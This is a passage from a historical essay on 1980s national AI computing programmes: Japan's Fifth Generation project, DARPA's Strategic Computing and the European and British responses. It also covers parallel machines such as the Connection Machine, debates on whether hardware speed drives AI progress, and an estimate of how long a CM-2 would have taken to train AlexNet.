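Bibel pointed out that an accountant would check the 1981 targets, a journalist would compare the results with public expectations, and an economist would look for economic impact. Bibel preferred to ask, as a scientist would, how the world differed from what it would have been without the project, and on that basis called the project an "outstanding success". The test's weakness is that nobody can observe what would have happened without the project. Ueda made the same point in 2018, adding that academic, economic, social and human results cannot sensibly be combined into one score. Ueda thought even 25 years was too short to judge the academic ideas.

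ICOT met the technical targets it did not drop. It reached 100 million logical inferences per second (LIPS), at least on the append benchmark, and built a complete operating system, PIMOS, in a language derived from logic. Bibel counted 133,000 lines of code in PIMOS and thought the project had proved that logic makes programmers faster "by orders of magnitude". That claim was not based on a comparison. Supporting it would have required measuring how long a similar team took to write a similar system in another language.

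The project was less successful at connecting knowledge processing to parallel hardware. Haridi and Sundström wrote that ICOT had only partly succeeded in translating Prolog-style programs into KL1, so it could not carry over much of its early work on language and constraints when it switched to KL1. Researchers at Haridi and Sundström's institute had found ways to combine the two programming styles, but too late for ICOT to use them. Chikayama acknowledged that giving up automatic search had widened the gap between KL1 and what applications needed, and offered MGTP as a way to fill it.

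The verdict of failure is accurate for commercial use. Bibel estimated in 1992 that the project's economic impact was "probably close to zero", though likely to grow. Kahaner and others who asked Japanese companies about it repeatedly got a polite "not much". ICOT and its partners made about 100 copies of the first PSI and 300 of the second, but Ueda counted only six copies of the 64-processor Multi-PSI.

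People still disagree about whether this should count against the project. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argued that the government had paid for basic research to benefit the international community, and that improving Japan's industrial competitiveness had never been the goal. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022), a history of the language, says that MITI started the project to boost Japan's computer industry, but also describes the project as a success in several ways. The planners did discuss moving from catching up with foreign companies to contributing to world science. But MITI was the ministry for industry, and most of ICOT's researchers were on loan from computer companies that were likely to use what they learned.

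Haridi and Sundström judged the project by both its scientific and its industrial results, and were harsher about the industrial ones. They saw a clear shift from special-purpose to general-purpose hardware from 1985 onwards, which ICOT was not flexible enough to follow. It could have worked out what small additions, such as support for tags, would make an ordinary processor good at running symbolic programs. They also thought a fixed ten-year plan was bad for research, because ICOT spent its last four years building prototypes of what it had designed in the middle period.

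Tick (1992) conceded in *ICOT Evaluation Report* that one could accuse ICOT of naively trying to leapfrog ordinary microprocessors, which were getting faster every year. The companies had gained some experience of processor design from the PIMs, but could presumably have gained it from a more conventional machine. Bibel thought that ordinary machines might keep overtaking special ones for a while, because they improved during the years it took to build a special one, but that machines designed for one style of programming would eventually win. Two years later KLIC suggested the opposite, and the makers of the Connection Machine had already switched to ordinary chips.

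The project is hardest to judge on AI ability, because ICOT had stopped trying to meet most of the 1981 targets. Fuchi explained in 1992 that nobody could complete a highly intelligent system in ten years, and that several Japanese companies were already developing their own translation systems.

ICOT wrote programs for law, biology and language, but the evaluators said little about their quality. Bibel, Tick, Shapiro, and Haridi and Sundström discussed languages, machines, software and people, but gave no measurements of whether the programs' answers were right. Haridi and Sundström noted that outside researchers had yet to evaluate ICOT's work on representing knowledge. The census experiment on the Connection Machine, by contrast, compared a program with human clerks. A similar test of the legal program would have compared its conclusions with those of lawyers on cases that had not been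 used to build it.

ICOT showed that parallel hardware could make large symbolic programs run much faster, but it did not show that slowness alone had made any of them useless.

Almost everyone judged the project's training of engineers a success, and Tick, who had seen it from the inside, gave the most detail. ICOT brought together engineers from rival companies, gave them electronic mail and contact with universities, and encouraged them to publish abroad. An unusually high proportion earned doctorates, and several became professors at major Japanese universities. Some left the companies that had sent them, which Tick suspected had surprised the employers, since large Japanese firms then expected people to stay for life. Haridi and Sundström thought that the engineers who had kept the PIM processors' caches consistent with each other had learned a valuable skill, because the most successful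 commercial parallel machines worked the same way.

Tick described these opinions as unsubstantiated and said that Japan had few institutes to compare with ICOT. Kahaner counted almost 200 Japanese researchers who passed through ICOT. The ¥54 billion that Ishikawa reported comes to about ¥270 million ($2 million) for each of them, which is very expensive if the project is judged only as a training scheme. Tick wanted a permanent national institute of computer science instead, which could have had the same effect without having to deliver advanced machines by a fixed date. Shapiro suggested 50 research grants of ¥10 million a year for groups around the world that wanted to use the software, which would have cost less per year than 1% of what the project had spent.

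### The objection to the foundations

Carl Hewitt, an American computer scientist, thought the project's trouble began with the choice of logic. In 1973 he had proposed the Actor model, in which a computation consists of independent processes that send each other messages. Kowalski had argued that computation is a kind of deduction. Hewitt replied that when several messages are on their way to one process, nothing in the program's premises determines which will arrive first, so the next step cannot be deduced.

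Hewitt gave the example of a counter that keeps sending itself the message "go" and adds one each time it arrives. Someone also sends it the message "stop", which is certain to arrive but may take any length of time. The counter therefore always stops, and it may stop at any number. A logic program has only finitely many choices at each step. If every sequence of choices ended, König's lemma implies that there would be only finitely many sequences, and so only finitely many answers. A logic program that could produce every number would therefore have to include a sequence that never ends, unlike the counter, which always stops.

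The argument is a stronger objection to Kowalski's general thesis than to ICOT's machines. KL1 already let the system pick any clause whose tests succeeded, without treating the choice as a deduction, and Bibel accepted that KL1 was not a purely logical language. He still claimed that the project had shown logic to be a uniform foundation for hardware and software. The argument weakens that claim, because KL1 dealt with the outside world through the part of the language that was not deduction.

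Hewitt also argued that programs made of clauses were slower and less modular than programs made of objects that exchange messages, and that this was a principal reason for the lack of commercial success. Object-oriented languages such as Java did become far more popular. But the obstacles Chikayama listed were enough to keep customers away, whatever the merits of the language. A company could not buy a PIM at a sensible price or run its existing programs on one.

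### How it came to be remembered as a failure

In *Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Fifth Generation* (*Pacific Historical Review*, 2019), Colin Garvey describes the project as the first large national AI programme free of both military influence and the profit motive. It was open to foreigners and planned no commercial products. Many American computer experts nevertheless portrayed it as a threat to US dominance in computing and the world economy. Governments in other rich countries believed them and funded their own AI projects.

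Much of the later disappointment may have come from people who had expected Japan to take over the computer industry and saw that it had not. Kahaner argued in 1992 that the impossibly high expectations were Western ones and that the project should be judged only on its own claims. Garvey observed in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (2018) that AI insiders had written most histories of the field, usually from a narrowly American point of view.

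The Japanese planners were partly responsible. The 90% accuracy figure for machine translation came from JIPDEC's committee, not from American experts. Bibel said that the first report had included its vision of intelligent machines for political reasons, and that the public had mistaken this vision for the final targets. Fuchi acknowledged that the 1981 conference had discussed "many different dreams", and defended this by saying that AI needed some optimism when most people thought it would never be of practical use. The plans had become much more modest by the time work started in 1982, but the press had already reported the earlier ambitions.

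The project's reputation as a failure lasted in Japan as well. The researcher who invited Ueda to give the 2018 lecture was born in 1981, the year of that first conference, and grew up thinking of the Fifth Generation as a past project that had failed badly. After hearing an earlier talk by Ueda and checking it against his own knowledge of programming languages, he wrote that the project could not simply be called a failure.

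## National programmes that answered Japan

When other countries began responding to the Fifth Generation project, ICOT had about forty researchers and no parallel machine. Their governments were reacting to the project's 1981 plan and to scientists at home who used it to ask for funding.

### The case for an American project

US military funding for AI had fallen in the 1970s, after researchers promised more than they delivered. In Garvey's account, Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford pioneer of expert systems, saw that a foreign threat could bring the money back. In an invited speech at the Tokyo conference in October 1981, he praised the Japanese project and called for more international cooperation. He then toured American computer science departments at his own expense, warning them about the project.

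In 1983 Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*. Its central technical idea was the one behind expert systems, that knowledge is the source of power in AI, and the book extended this idea to nations. Feigenbaum and McCorduck argued that knowledge would soon matter more to a country's wealth than raw materials. Japan had few raw materials, so it had to build a knowledge industry, and success would make it the dominant industrial power. They warned that the United States would become "the first great postindustrial agrarian society" unless it started a large project of its own.

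ICOT's technical idea was a poor reason to fear it. In 1982, Feigenbaum had called knowledge acquisition AI's critical bottleneck. If he was right, faster inference machines would help a country little until it had collected enough knowledge for them to use, and ICOT's plans for collecting knowledge were much less definite than its plans for machines.

John McCarthy, the creator of Lisp, visited ICOT and reviewed the book. In *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck*, McCarthy (1983) agreed that expert systems would become more important. He had little doubt that ICOT would build its parallel logic machines, because he considered the work straightforward engineering, and ICOT did later build them, as the PIMs. He was much less sure about the larger goal of machine intelligence, because common sense needed scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. When he asked who at ICOT was working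 on common sense, he was told "no-one". He thought the subject probably did not suit engineers on three-year loans from computer companies.

McCarthy also opposed an American project modelled on the Apollo moon landings. Apollo's planners could foresee the whole project, so they could concentrate on the planned work and cut everything else. He thought this approach would be disastrous in AI, where nobody could predict which research would matter. He wanted the government to choose among researchers' own proposals. That arrangement suited established scientists like him, but his objection looks sound given what the US government did next.

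Part of the alarm over Japan's Fifth Generation project came from confusing it with another project. Gaines, in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, pointed out that Japan's industry ministry was funding the two separately. The other project, which began in January 1982 and was to last eight years, aimed to build a conventional supercomputer that could do 10 billion floating-point operations a second, in direct competition with American makers such as Cray. Much of the press treated the two projects as one, so worries about the American lead in supercomputers became worries about the Fifth Generation.

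The book cannot have started the main American responses, which Garvey describes as following it within months. American computer executives were already planning a joint research company early in 1982, and the US military's first draft of a programme dates from that September. Feigenbaum's tour may have helped, but so did others, including Michael Dertouzos, the director of MIT's computer science laboratory, who wrote to the presidents of computer companies to warn them about Japan.

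### How DARPA got the money

The largest American response was DARPA's Strategic Computing programme. Its main history is *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), which DARPA commissioned but stopped funding before it was finished. According to the book, the programme's two founders had different goals for it.

Robert Kahn, who directed DARPA's computing office, wanted to restore support for university research and thought that chips, parallel computers and AI were all ready for rapid progress. Many people in the field blamed AI's earlier disappointments on weak computers. Roland and Shiman cite an estimate that the brain does 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations a second, while computers of the late 1970s did about 2 × 10⁷. Kahn's draft of September 1982 asked for between $648 million and $730 million over six years, and justified the sum by citing competition with Japan.

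Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, did not think the Fifth Generation was a major threat. He believed Japan mainly wanted machine translation. But he saw that the Japanese project could help him win new money from Congress, and congressional staff had advised him to bring a specific proposal. Kahn expected useful weapons to follow from good research, but could not say which ones or when. Cooper wanted to choose the weapons first and use them to guide the research.

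The Defense Department asked a task force of the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, to find military applications for what the task force's minutes called "a new class of super symbolic processors", which nobody had built yet. Clinton Kelly of DARPA helped to choose three applications, partly because they would interest the armed services, according to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate and Battle Management*. There was one for each service, according to *Computer technology*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology. The Army would get a vehicle that drove itself, the Air Force an assistant for fighter pilots, and the Navy a system to help commanders manage a battle.

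### The plan and its speeds

DARPA's *Strategic Computing*, the plan published on 28 October 1983, budgeted $50 million for the 1984 fiscal year, $95 million for 1985 and $150 million for 1986, and about $600 million in total for the first five years. Of the money for the first three years, 54% was for chips, computers and AI software, 27% for shared equipment and services, and only 16% for the three applications. Roland and Shiman put the programme's eventual cost at $1 billion over ten years, more than twice what Japan spent on the Fifth Generation.

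DARPA arranged the work in layers. From the bottom up, they were:

1. shared services, such as computer networks and factories that quickly turned researchers' designs into chips;
2. faster and smaller chips, some of them resistant to radiation;
3. new computers, including parallel machines with 1,000 processors;
4. AI software for vision, speech, natural language and expert systems, which many applications could share;
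5. the three military applications.

Each layer set the requirements for the one below. The vehicle, for example, had to travel at up to 60 kilometres an hour, so its software had to find obstacles in a fraction of a second, which required a very fast computer. That computer also had to fit inside the vehicle, so it needed better chips to stay within about 15 cubic feet and a kilowatt of power.

DARPA calculated the speeds by scaling up from laboratory programs.

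| Task | Speed DARPA thought it needed |
|---|---|
| Vehicle: vision | 10–100 billion instructions a second |
| Vehicle: navigation | 6,500 rules, applied 7,000 times a second |
| Pilot's assistant: recognizing speech in the cockpit | 40 million instructions a second |
| Battle management: expert systems | 20,000 rules, 10 billion instructions a second |
| Battle management: natural language | 1 billion instructions a second |
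| Battle management: 10,000-word speech recognition | 20 billion instructions a second |

The most powerful serial computers of the time ran 30 to 40 million instructions a second. Typical expert systems had 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them a second. The cockpit task needed no more speed than a large existing computer had, but in a much smaller machine. The other tasks needed computers roughly 30 to 3,000 times faster. DARPA argued for massive parallelism because it expected faster circuits to improve serial computers by at most 20 to 30% a year, and a 300-fold gain would then take more than twenty years.

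The estimates were rough, and some were inconsistent. Elsewhere in the plan, DARPA estimated that the vehicle's vision would eventually need a trillion operations a second, and called this a millionfold improvement. But it also said that existing machines of reasonable cost could do up to 100 million operations a second, and a trillion is only ten thousand times the speed of the fastest of these. The millionfold figure is right only for a computer that does a million operations a second, about the speed of a Lisp machine.

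A more serious problem is that these speeds are based on the assumption that the laboratory programs would do the job if they ran faster. In one university experiment, a robot moving down a corridor stopped after every metre to analyse the scene for 15 minutes. It would have needed a computer about a thousand times faster to travel at walking pace, and one about 15,000 times faster to travel at 60 kilometres an hour. Yet DARPA acknowledged that existing vision programs could recognize objects only in very narrow settings, and that they needed to handle shadows, partly hidden objects and unfamiliar angles. Faster computers alone would not have corrected these faults. Similarly, DARPA wrote that getting knowledge from experts and putting it into usable form was the most time-consuming part of building an expert system.

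### The parallel machines

DARPA planned to build six to eight general-purpose parallel machines, compare them on the same programs, and develop the best two or three further. At first it was more interested in how well a design scaled than in raw speed. It wrote that knowing a program ran 50 times faster on 100 processors than on one was more useful than knowing the machine's maximum speed. Speedup is a better measure than peak speed, but it can still overstate a parallel machine's advantage if the single-processor program is slow, as the comparisons with Lisp versions of OPS5 had shown.

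Three of the machines that DARPA supported took very different approaches:

- **The Butterfly** came from Bolt, Beranek and Newman, a Massachusetts company where Kahn had once worked. It was a MIMD machine with up to 256 ordinary Motorola microprocessors. Each had its own memory and could also read the others' through a network of switches, so the programmer could treat all the memory as shared.
- **Warp**, from Carnegie Mellon University, had only ten processors, but each was fast at arithmetic. They worked like an assembly line. To find the edges of a road in a camera image, the first processor might smooth a few pixels and pass them to the second, which would look for sharp changes in brightness while the first smoothed the next few. Warp could do at most 100 million floating-point operations a second. DARPA had wanted a signal-processing machine that could do a billion operations a second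 by 1986.
- **The Connection Machine** had far more processors than either, and DARPA was its main early customer.

None of these machines was designed for the vehicle's whole task. Warp suited the first stage of vision, which applies the same arithmetic to every part of the image. Route planning involves irregular decisions that suit a machine like the Butterfly. DARPA intended to combine several kinds of processor into one computer, but only in the programme's last phase.

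### Why the layers did not connect

Roland and Shiman concluded that the programme produced some remarkable technology but never achieved machine intelligence, because "the connection failed". Several of the reasons for this failure were already present in the 1983 plan.

DARPA wanted vision software that could handle simple terrain by 1986 and landmarks by 1988, but did not plan to build its high-performance computers for AI until 1988 or later. The vehicle's engineers could not wait for the computers it was meant to use, so they made the first runs with commercial equipment. In public demonstrations the vehicle followed a paved road for up to 4.5 kilometres at up to 10 kilometres an hour. Later tests reached about 20 kilometres an hour, a third of the planned speed. Following a paved road is also much easier than crossing open country.

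The AI software was also less general than the plan required. Kahn hoped to build general programs that engineers could adapt to any use. This was plausible for speech, since a program that recognizes spoken words could be useful in a cockpit or on a ship. But DARPA conceded that planning and reasoning software depended strongly on the application and had to be designed for each one. Planning an air strike, for example, requires different knowledge from steering a vehicle around a ditch. An expert system's reasoning procedure could be reused, but it was easier to build than the knowledge base, which had to be written for each application.

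Software also kept the AI programs off the parallel machines. DARPA had bought its contractors Lisp machines, which had one processor each, and it acknowledged that most existing languages did not work for highly parallel computers. Programmers would have had to rewrite their AI programs for each new machine to find out whether it helped, and the likely gain was uncertain. Even the machine that Gupta's group recommended for rule programs would have applied only about half as many rules a second as the vehicle needed.

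Kahn and Cooper's compromise made these problems harder to solve. Kahn's researchers needed freedom to follow whatever looked promising, while Cooper's contractors needed working components by fixed dates. Both men also left DARPA within a few months of each other in 1985, before most of the components existed. McCarthy had predicted roughly this trouble, though the plan was looser than Apollo's and DARPA expected to revise it.

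### Britain, Europe and the American companies

The other responses to Japan focused less on parallel machines for AI. Britain's Alvey programme, named after the chairman of the committee that proposed it, ran for five years from 1983 and cost about £350 million, or $500 million, of which the government paid more than half and companies the rest. The programme covered chip technology, software engineering, how people interact with computers, and "intelligent knowledge-based systems", its name for applied AI. In its main parallel computer project, Flagship, the computer company ICL, Manchester University and Imperial College, where Kowalski worked, designed a machine for logic programming and similar languages.

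ESPRIT, the European Community's programme, was the largest, at $1.5 billion over its first five years. The Community approved a pilot phase in 1982, before DARPA published its plan for Strategic Computing, although Garvey writes that the size of Strategic Computing inspired ESPRIT. The programme covered chips, software, office systems, factory automation and "advanced information processing", which included AI. A project led by Philips compared several designs for parallel machines, each built around a different style of programming. If the five areas had received equal shares, about $300 million would have gone to the one that included AI, and parallel hardware would have received only part of that.

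American companies formed their own consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). William Norris, chairman of the computer maker Control Data, called the first meeting in early 1982, and MCC opened in September 1983. Roland and Shiman count nineteen member companies at the opening, and Garvey counts thirteen. The members spent about $300 million over eight years. Each company paid to join and then paid for the research it wanted. For three years, only the companies that had funded a piece of research could use its patents.

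MCC worked on computer-aided design, chip packaging, software and computer architecture. Parallel machines for AI fell under architecture, which would have received about $9 million a year if the four areas had shared the budget equally. MCC's best-known AI project, Cyc, did not need a parallel machine. Its staff tried to give a computer common sense by writing down everyday facts and rules by hand. Fahlman and Hillis had wanted a faster way to search such a store of knowledge, but Cyc's founder, Douglas Lenat, thought building the store was more urgent.

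### The cutbacks

US spending on AI began to fall in the late 1980s. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) found that the field had depended largely on public money and that most federal funding came from DARPA, so DARPA's decisions affected almost every American AI laboratory.

Strategic Computing came under budget pressure before its results could be judged. In December 1985 Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings law to reduce the federal deficit. The law ended the growth in defence spending and, according to Roland and Shiman, disrupted the programme, whose first AI software targets fell in 1986. The 1983 plan implied spending of about $150 million a year from 1986 to 1988 and a peak around 1990, but the programme averaged about $100 million a year over its ten years.

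The change of managers explains better than the smaller budget why AI lost more than other parts of the programme. Saul Amarel, an AI researcher, ran the computing office after Kahn, and in November 1987 the mathematician Jack Schwartz replaced him. Schwartz was the source of the brain estimates that Waltz used, which put a machine with the brain's power decades away. He doubted that AI was ready for heavy investment and cut its funding sharply. He thought DARPA should wait for a technology that was about to take off, as a surfer waits for a wave, and then invest in it.

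Schwartz doubted AI partly because of its results. By 1987 the vehicle was still following roads, and many of the companies that had bought expert systems were disappointed with them. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, long-standing critics of AI, argued at the time that the systems had not performed as their makers promised. The market for Lisp machines also collapsed in 1987, because ordinary workstations could by then run Lisp well enough at a much lower price. A manager with more faith in AI might have given it longer, as Amarel's office had, but any manager would have had less money to distribute and fewer successes to cite.

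The British government did not replace Alvey with a programme of similar size when it ended in 1988, but ESPRIT began a larger second phase that year. DARPA dropped the weaker parts of Strategic Computing and moved the stronger ones, including the parallel machines, into a new programme called high-performance computing. The new programme focused on "grand challenges" in science, such as climate modelling, instead of machine intelligence, and it paid for many of the CM-5s.

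## Did the projects share a theory that hardware comes first?

The designers of the 1980s projects all complained that AI programs ran too slowly, but they disagreed about what the programs needed besides speed. Their projects had combined fast parallel hardware with a plan for making machines intelligent. DARPA separated the two when it turned its parallel machines over to climate models and other scientific problems.

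| Project | Bottleneck the designers named | What faster hardware would do | Where the intelligence would come from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection Machine, as Hillis planned it | Finding the relevant facts in a large store | Search a whole network of common sense at once | Facts written by hand | Hardly anyone ran semantic networks on it; scientists bought the later models |
| Waltz's group at Thinking Machines | Writing rules by hand | Compare a new case with every stored one | Examples that people had already judged | Beat the census expert system on old data |
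| DADO and NON-VON | Matching rules to facts | Check all the rules at once | Mostly experts' rules | Prototypes; existing rule programs had little parallelism |
| SNAP and IXM2 | Following links one at a time | Pass markers along many links at once | Hand-built networks and, in translation, stored examples | Small working machines |
| Fifth Generation | Slow inference on von Neumann computers | Make 100 million to 1 billion inferences a second | Knowledge written as logic | Reached the lower speed target on a simple test; dropped most of the AI targets |
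| Strategic Computing | Vision, speech and expert systems too slow for use in the field | Run laboratory programs in real time | General AI software plus knowledge for each application | Some good components that never worked together |

### Speed as part of the problem

None of these plans relied on speed alone. Hillis was the most explicit about this. In his 1985 thesis, he wrote that part of the problem with the computer was speed, and part was that "we do not yet fully understand the algorithms of thinking".

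Hillis's example of describing Picasso's picture shows how he divided the two. A program would first need to process hundreds of thousands of points to find lines, regions and shadows. Then it would build a three-dimensional model of the scene and match the shapes against a library of known forms. It would also need common sense, because recognizing a horse's tail depends partly on expecting one at the end of a horse. Finally, it would have to decide what to mention, since "Two hills, partially obscured by lifeforms" might be accurate but would not satisfy anyone. He thought researchers knew just enough about each stage to write a program for simple pictures, but that it would be extremely slow.

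So his version of the speed claim assumed that workable methods already existed. Faster hardware would let the program consider and reject irrelevant facts, such as that people often sit on chairs, but it would not supply the facts or the library of forms.

Fuchi also wanted far more powerful computers, but he started from logic, and ICOT designed its processors to run a language it had already chosen. DARPA planned chips, computers and AI software together, and based the requirements for all of them on the military applications. "Hardware first" fits Thinking Machines best, because the company built a machine for AI researchers and then had to look for other users.

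Few of the projects properly tested the speed claim. A proper test requires a program that is useless when slow and useful when fast. The census coder came closest, and Dow Jones paid for a text search that ran on a Connection Machine. Rule programs gained more from better software on one processor than from parallel hardware. ICOT's programs ran much faster on many processors, but nobody showed that they had been useless on one. DARPA's vehicle needed more accurate vision as well as faster vision.

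### Machines that matched a theory of knowledge

The architecture claim puts a theory before the hardware, although it looks like hardware-first thinking. An engineer who wants to match a machine to the structure of knowledge has to decide what that structure is. Fahlman thought it was a network of concepts. Stolfo and Shaw designed DADO around rules, and ICOT designed its processors around steps of deduction. Each design could suit one kind of program, but the theories of thought behind them could not all be correct.

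One of Hillis's two reasons for expecting a highly parallel machine to work was that the brain already works that way. He wrote that a serial computer could take many hours to answer "Will my apple fall if I drop it?" from a large store of common sense, while a person answers almost instantly. But a person may answer by following links between concepts, as Hillis's machine would, or by remembering things that fell, as Waltz thought people usually did.

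Hillis's other reason, which had little to do with minds, was that many calculations run well in parallel when the processors have the same arrangement as the data. For example, to blur a picture of a million points, each point can have its own processor, which averages the values of its four neighbours. Every processor passes its value right, left, up and down in turn, so the machine does four million additions in the time of four. The same reasoning applied to his simulated chip, although he remarked that the brain, as far as anyone knew, was not particularly good at simulating transistors.

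By 1988 the company's staff were making the case for parallel machines without mentioning minds. Tucker and Robertson argued that demand for computing was growing faster than the technology improved. Building serial computers from exotic components was expensive and caused maintenance problems, while parallel machines became more advantageous as problems grew, because more data meant more work could be done at once. One forerunner they listed, Goodyear's Massively Parallel Processor, had 16,384 processors in a grid, each able to communicate only with its neighbours. It was used mainly to process satellite images, so a machine of that size could be justified without a theory of AI.

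The best available test of the claim went against it. Chikayama's group ran KL1 on a PIM processor in two ways, and the version that used ordinary compiled C was on average as fast as the one that used the processor's special features. Nobody made a similar comparison for semantic networks, where a matched machine was most likely to show an advantage. Strategic Computing did not depend on the claim, because DARPA treated the choice of architecture as an engineering question and planned to fund six to eight different designs and compare them.

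### Who expected computing to replace knowledge

Few researchers believed that computing power could replace hand-written knowledge. Waltz's group held this view most clearly and put it in the title of its census paper with Creecy, *Trading MIPS and Memory for Knowledge Engineering*. Hillis came close to it with his evolved sorting programs, as did Fahlman when he turned to neural networks. The other projects all needed people to write down most of what the machine would know.

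Even Waltz expected an intelligent machine to need some built-in structure, and the census program still relied on clerks, who had coded the examples it learned from. The claim was also hard to hold in the 1980s, when expert systems were AI's commercial success and large sets of labelled examples were rare.

### Moravec and raw power

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave computing power a much larger role. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) wrote that machines had become vastly more capable in the thirty years since the first modern computers, yet human performance in most areas "seems as elusive as ever". He attributed this to the machines still being far too slow. An earlier essay, *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976), has sections on measuring the processing power of nervous systems and on connecting and programming many processors.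 He was interested in parallelism as a way to get more power.

He later used the retina, the layer at the back of the eye that detects edges and movement, to estimate the computing power needed to match the brain. According to Moravec (1998), *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, the retina makes about a million detections ten times a second. A computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection, or 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS) in total. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it should take about 100 million MIPS. The last step is the weakest, because it assumes that a given volume of brain does as much computing as the same volume of retina.

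A full CM-2 could do about 2,500 MIPS on 32-bit additions. On Moravec's scale, it equaled two and a half retinas and was 40,000 times too slow to match a brain. But Hillis had used a comparison with the brain to argue that computers already had enough processing power and were wasting it.

Hillis worked out what he needed from a program he wanted to run, a search of a semantic network, and DARPA scaled up the programs in its laboratories. Moravec instead started from the size of the brain. He thought intelligence would still require programs, but expected them to keep pace with the machines. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) argued that AI performance tends to improve as fast as researchers get access to faster hardware, and expected cheap machines to match the brain in the 2020s.

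John McCarthy disagreed with Moravec from the start. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy doubted that AI's existing ideas would be enough even with a billion times more processing power, a thousand times what Moravec considered necessary. He also thought that computers of the time could reach human-level intelligence if someone programmed them well enough. On that view, no project that began with hardware was working on the main problem. Hillis's position was between theirs, since he blamed both the algorithms and the speed.

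The Connection Machine is a difficult case for Moravec's argument. According to *AI's Sudden Boil*, a page on his website, computers for AI research became much cheaper between 1960 and 1990, but an individual AI program still had only about 1 MIPS. In comments published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a critic asked whose computer he meant. If progress depends on the typical researcher's machine, funders could speed it up by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. If it depends on the fastest machine any researcher could use, Moravec had to show what that was, and the critic cited the Connection Machine. A CM-2 had 2,500 times the power Moravec described, but its arrival didn't produce a comparable jump in AI.

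Moravec gave a partial answer in 1998, when he wrote that nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to make one artificial person when millions of real ones were available cheaply. Supercomputers would go to scientific calculations, which had no cheaper substitute. That fits Thinking Machines fairly well. The company sold most of its machines for science, so we can learn little from them about what the same computing power would have done for AI.

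### How long a CM-2 would have taken to train AlexNet

The substitution claim got a strong test in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network, later called AlexNet, to recognize objects in photographs. It learned from 1.2 million labelled images, without hand-written descriptions of what a dog or a boat looks like, and did far better than earlier programs. It was the kind of program Waltz had hoped for, and it is possible to estimate how long the best Connection Machine of the 1980s would have needed to train it.

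OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* works out the amount of computing in two ways:

- **Counting operations.** Processing one image once takes 0.75 billion multiplications, each followed by an addition, so 1.5 billion operations. Training takes about three times as many, because the program also works backwards through the network to correct it. AlexNet went through 1.2 million images 90 times. The rounded inputs multiply to 4.9 × 10¹⁷ operations, and OpenAI gives 4.7 × 10¹⁷.
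- **Timing the hardware.** AlexNet trained for five to six days on two graphics chips, each with a peak of 1.58 trillion operations a second. If the chips ran at a third of their peak, the total is 5 × 10¹⁷.

*Introducing the Distributed Training Interactive Simulator*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, gives the same chips, training time and number of images. OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three, so 5 × 10¹⁷ is a reasonable round figure.

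The CM-2's speed is harder to settle because sources differ more than tenfold. Thinking Machines' *Connection Machine Model CM-2 Technical Summary* (1987) gives several speeds for different tasks. Netlib's supercomputer description gives 7 million operations a second for each floating-point chip, and a full machine had 2,048 of them. *The Connection Machine CM-2*, a set of lecture slides, gives a peak of 32 billion operations a second.

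| Operations per second | What the figure describes | Time to train AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 billion | Multiplying large matrices, 64-bit numbers | 6.3 years |
| 3.5 billion | Multiplying large matrices, 32-bit numbers | 4.5 years |
| 5 billion | Tucker and Robertson's figure for large matrices | 3.2 years |
| 14 billion | All 2,048 chips at Netlib's speed | 1.1 years |
| 32 billion | Highest quoted peak | 6 months |

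The matrix figures are the right ones to use because training a neural network consists largely of multiplying matrices, and the company's benchmark included the time that processors spent exchanging data. The two highest figures assume that every chip is always busy. Thinking Machines warned that even its short-burst rate of 5 to 10 billion was rarely sustained. AlexNet used 32-bit numbers, which would favour 3.5 billion, but a whole training program seldom runs as fast as a tuned benchmark. At 2.5 billion, training would take about six years, so a team that started when the CM-2 went on sale in April 1987 would have finished in the summer of 1993.

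Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a billion times as many as AlexNet. A CM-2 would need 6.3 billion years to perform that many operations, longer than the Earth has existed. Epoch AI calls the estimate uncertain because xAI's public statements were vague, but even if it were ten times too high, the CM-2 would still need about 600 million years. Epoch AI estimates that the run cost $490 million, more than Japan spent on the whole Fifth Generation project, without adjusting for inflation.

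These sums leave out most of what AlexNet's makers had and nobody in 1987 did. Nobody had a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs. People ran back-propagation on Connection Machines, but researchers had not yet found some of the methods that made large networks train well, such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it does not simply memorize its examples. The CM-2 had 512 megabytes of memory, a twelfth of what AlexNet's two graphics chips had between them. The six years also cover only a single successful run. The census researchers valued their CM-2 because it let them try many versions of a program, which a team waiting six years for each result could not have done.

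By 1993 hardware was less of an obstacle. A CM-5 with 1,024 processors had a peak speed of about 131 billion operations a second, and at half that speed it could have trained AlexNet in about three months. The machine cost more than $30 million, so hardly anyone could have reserved one for that long. The photographs and methods used to train AlexNet were also not yet available.

Learning programs of the 1980s used far less computing power than this. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimates the computing used to train well-known learning systems. Its trend rises from about 3 × 10⁴ operations in 1952 to 2 × 10¹⁴ in 2010, doubling roughly every 21 months. The trend is based on only 19 systems, so its 1987 value of about 3 × 10¹⁰ operations is rough. A CM-2 could have done that many in about ten seconds, but a computer doing a million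 operations a second could also have done them overnight, in seven or eight hours. Researchers seem to have sized their programs for the machines they had, as Moravec's argument implies, and the arrival of much faster ones in a few laboratories made little difference.

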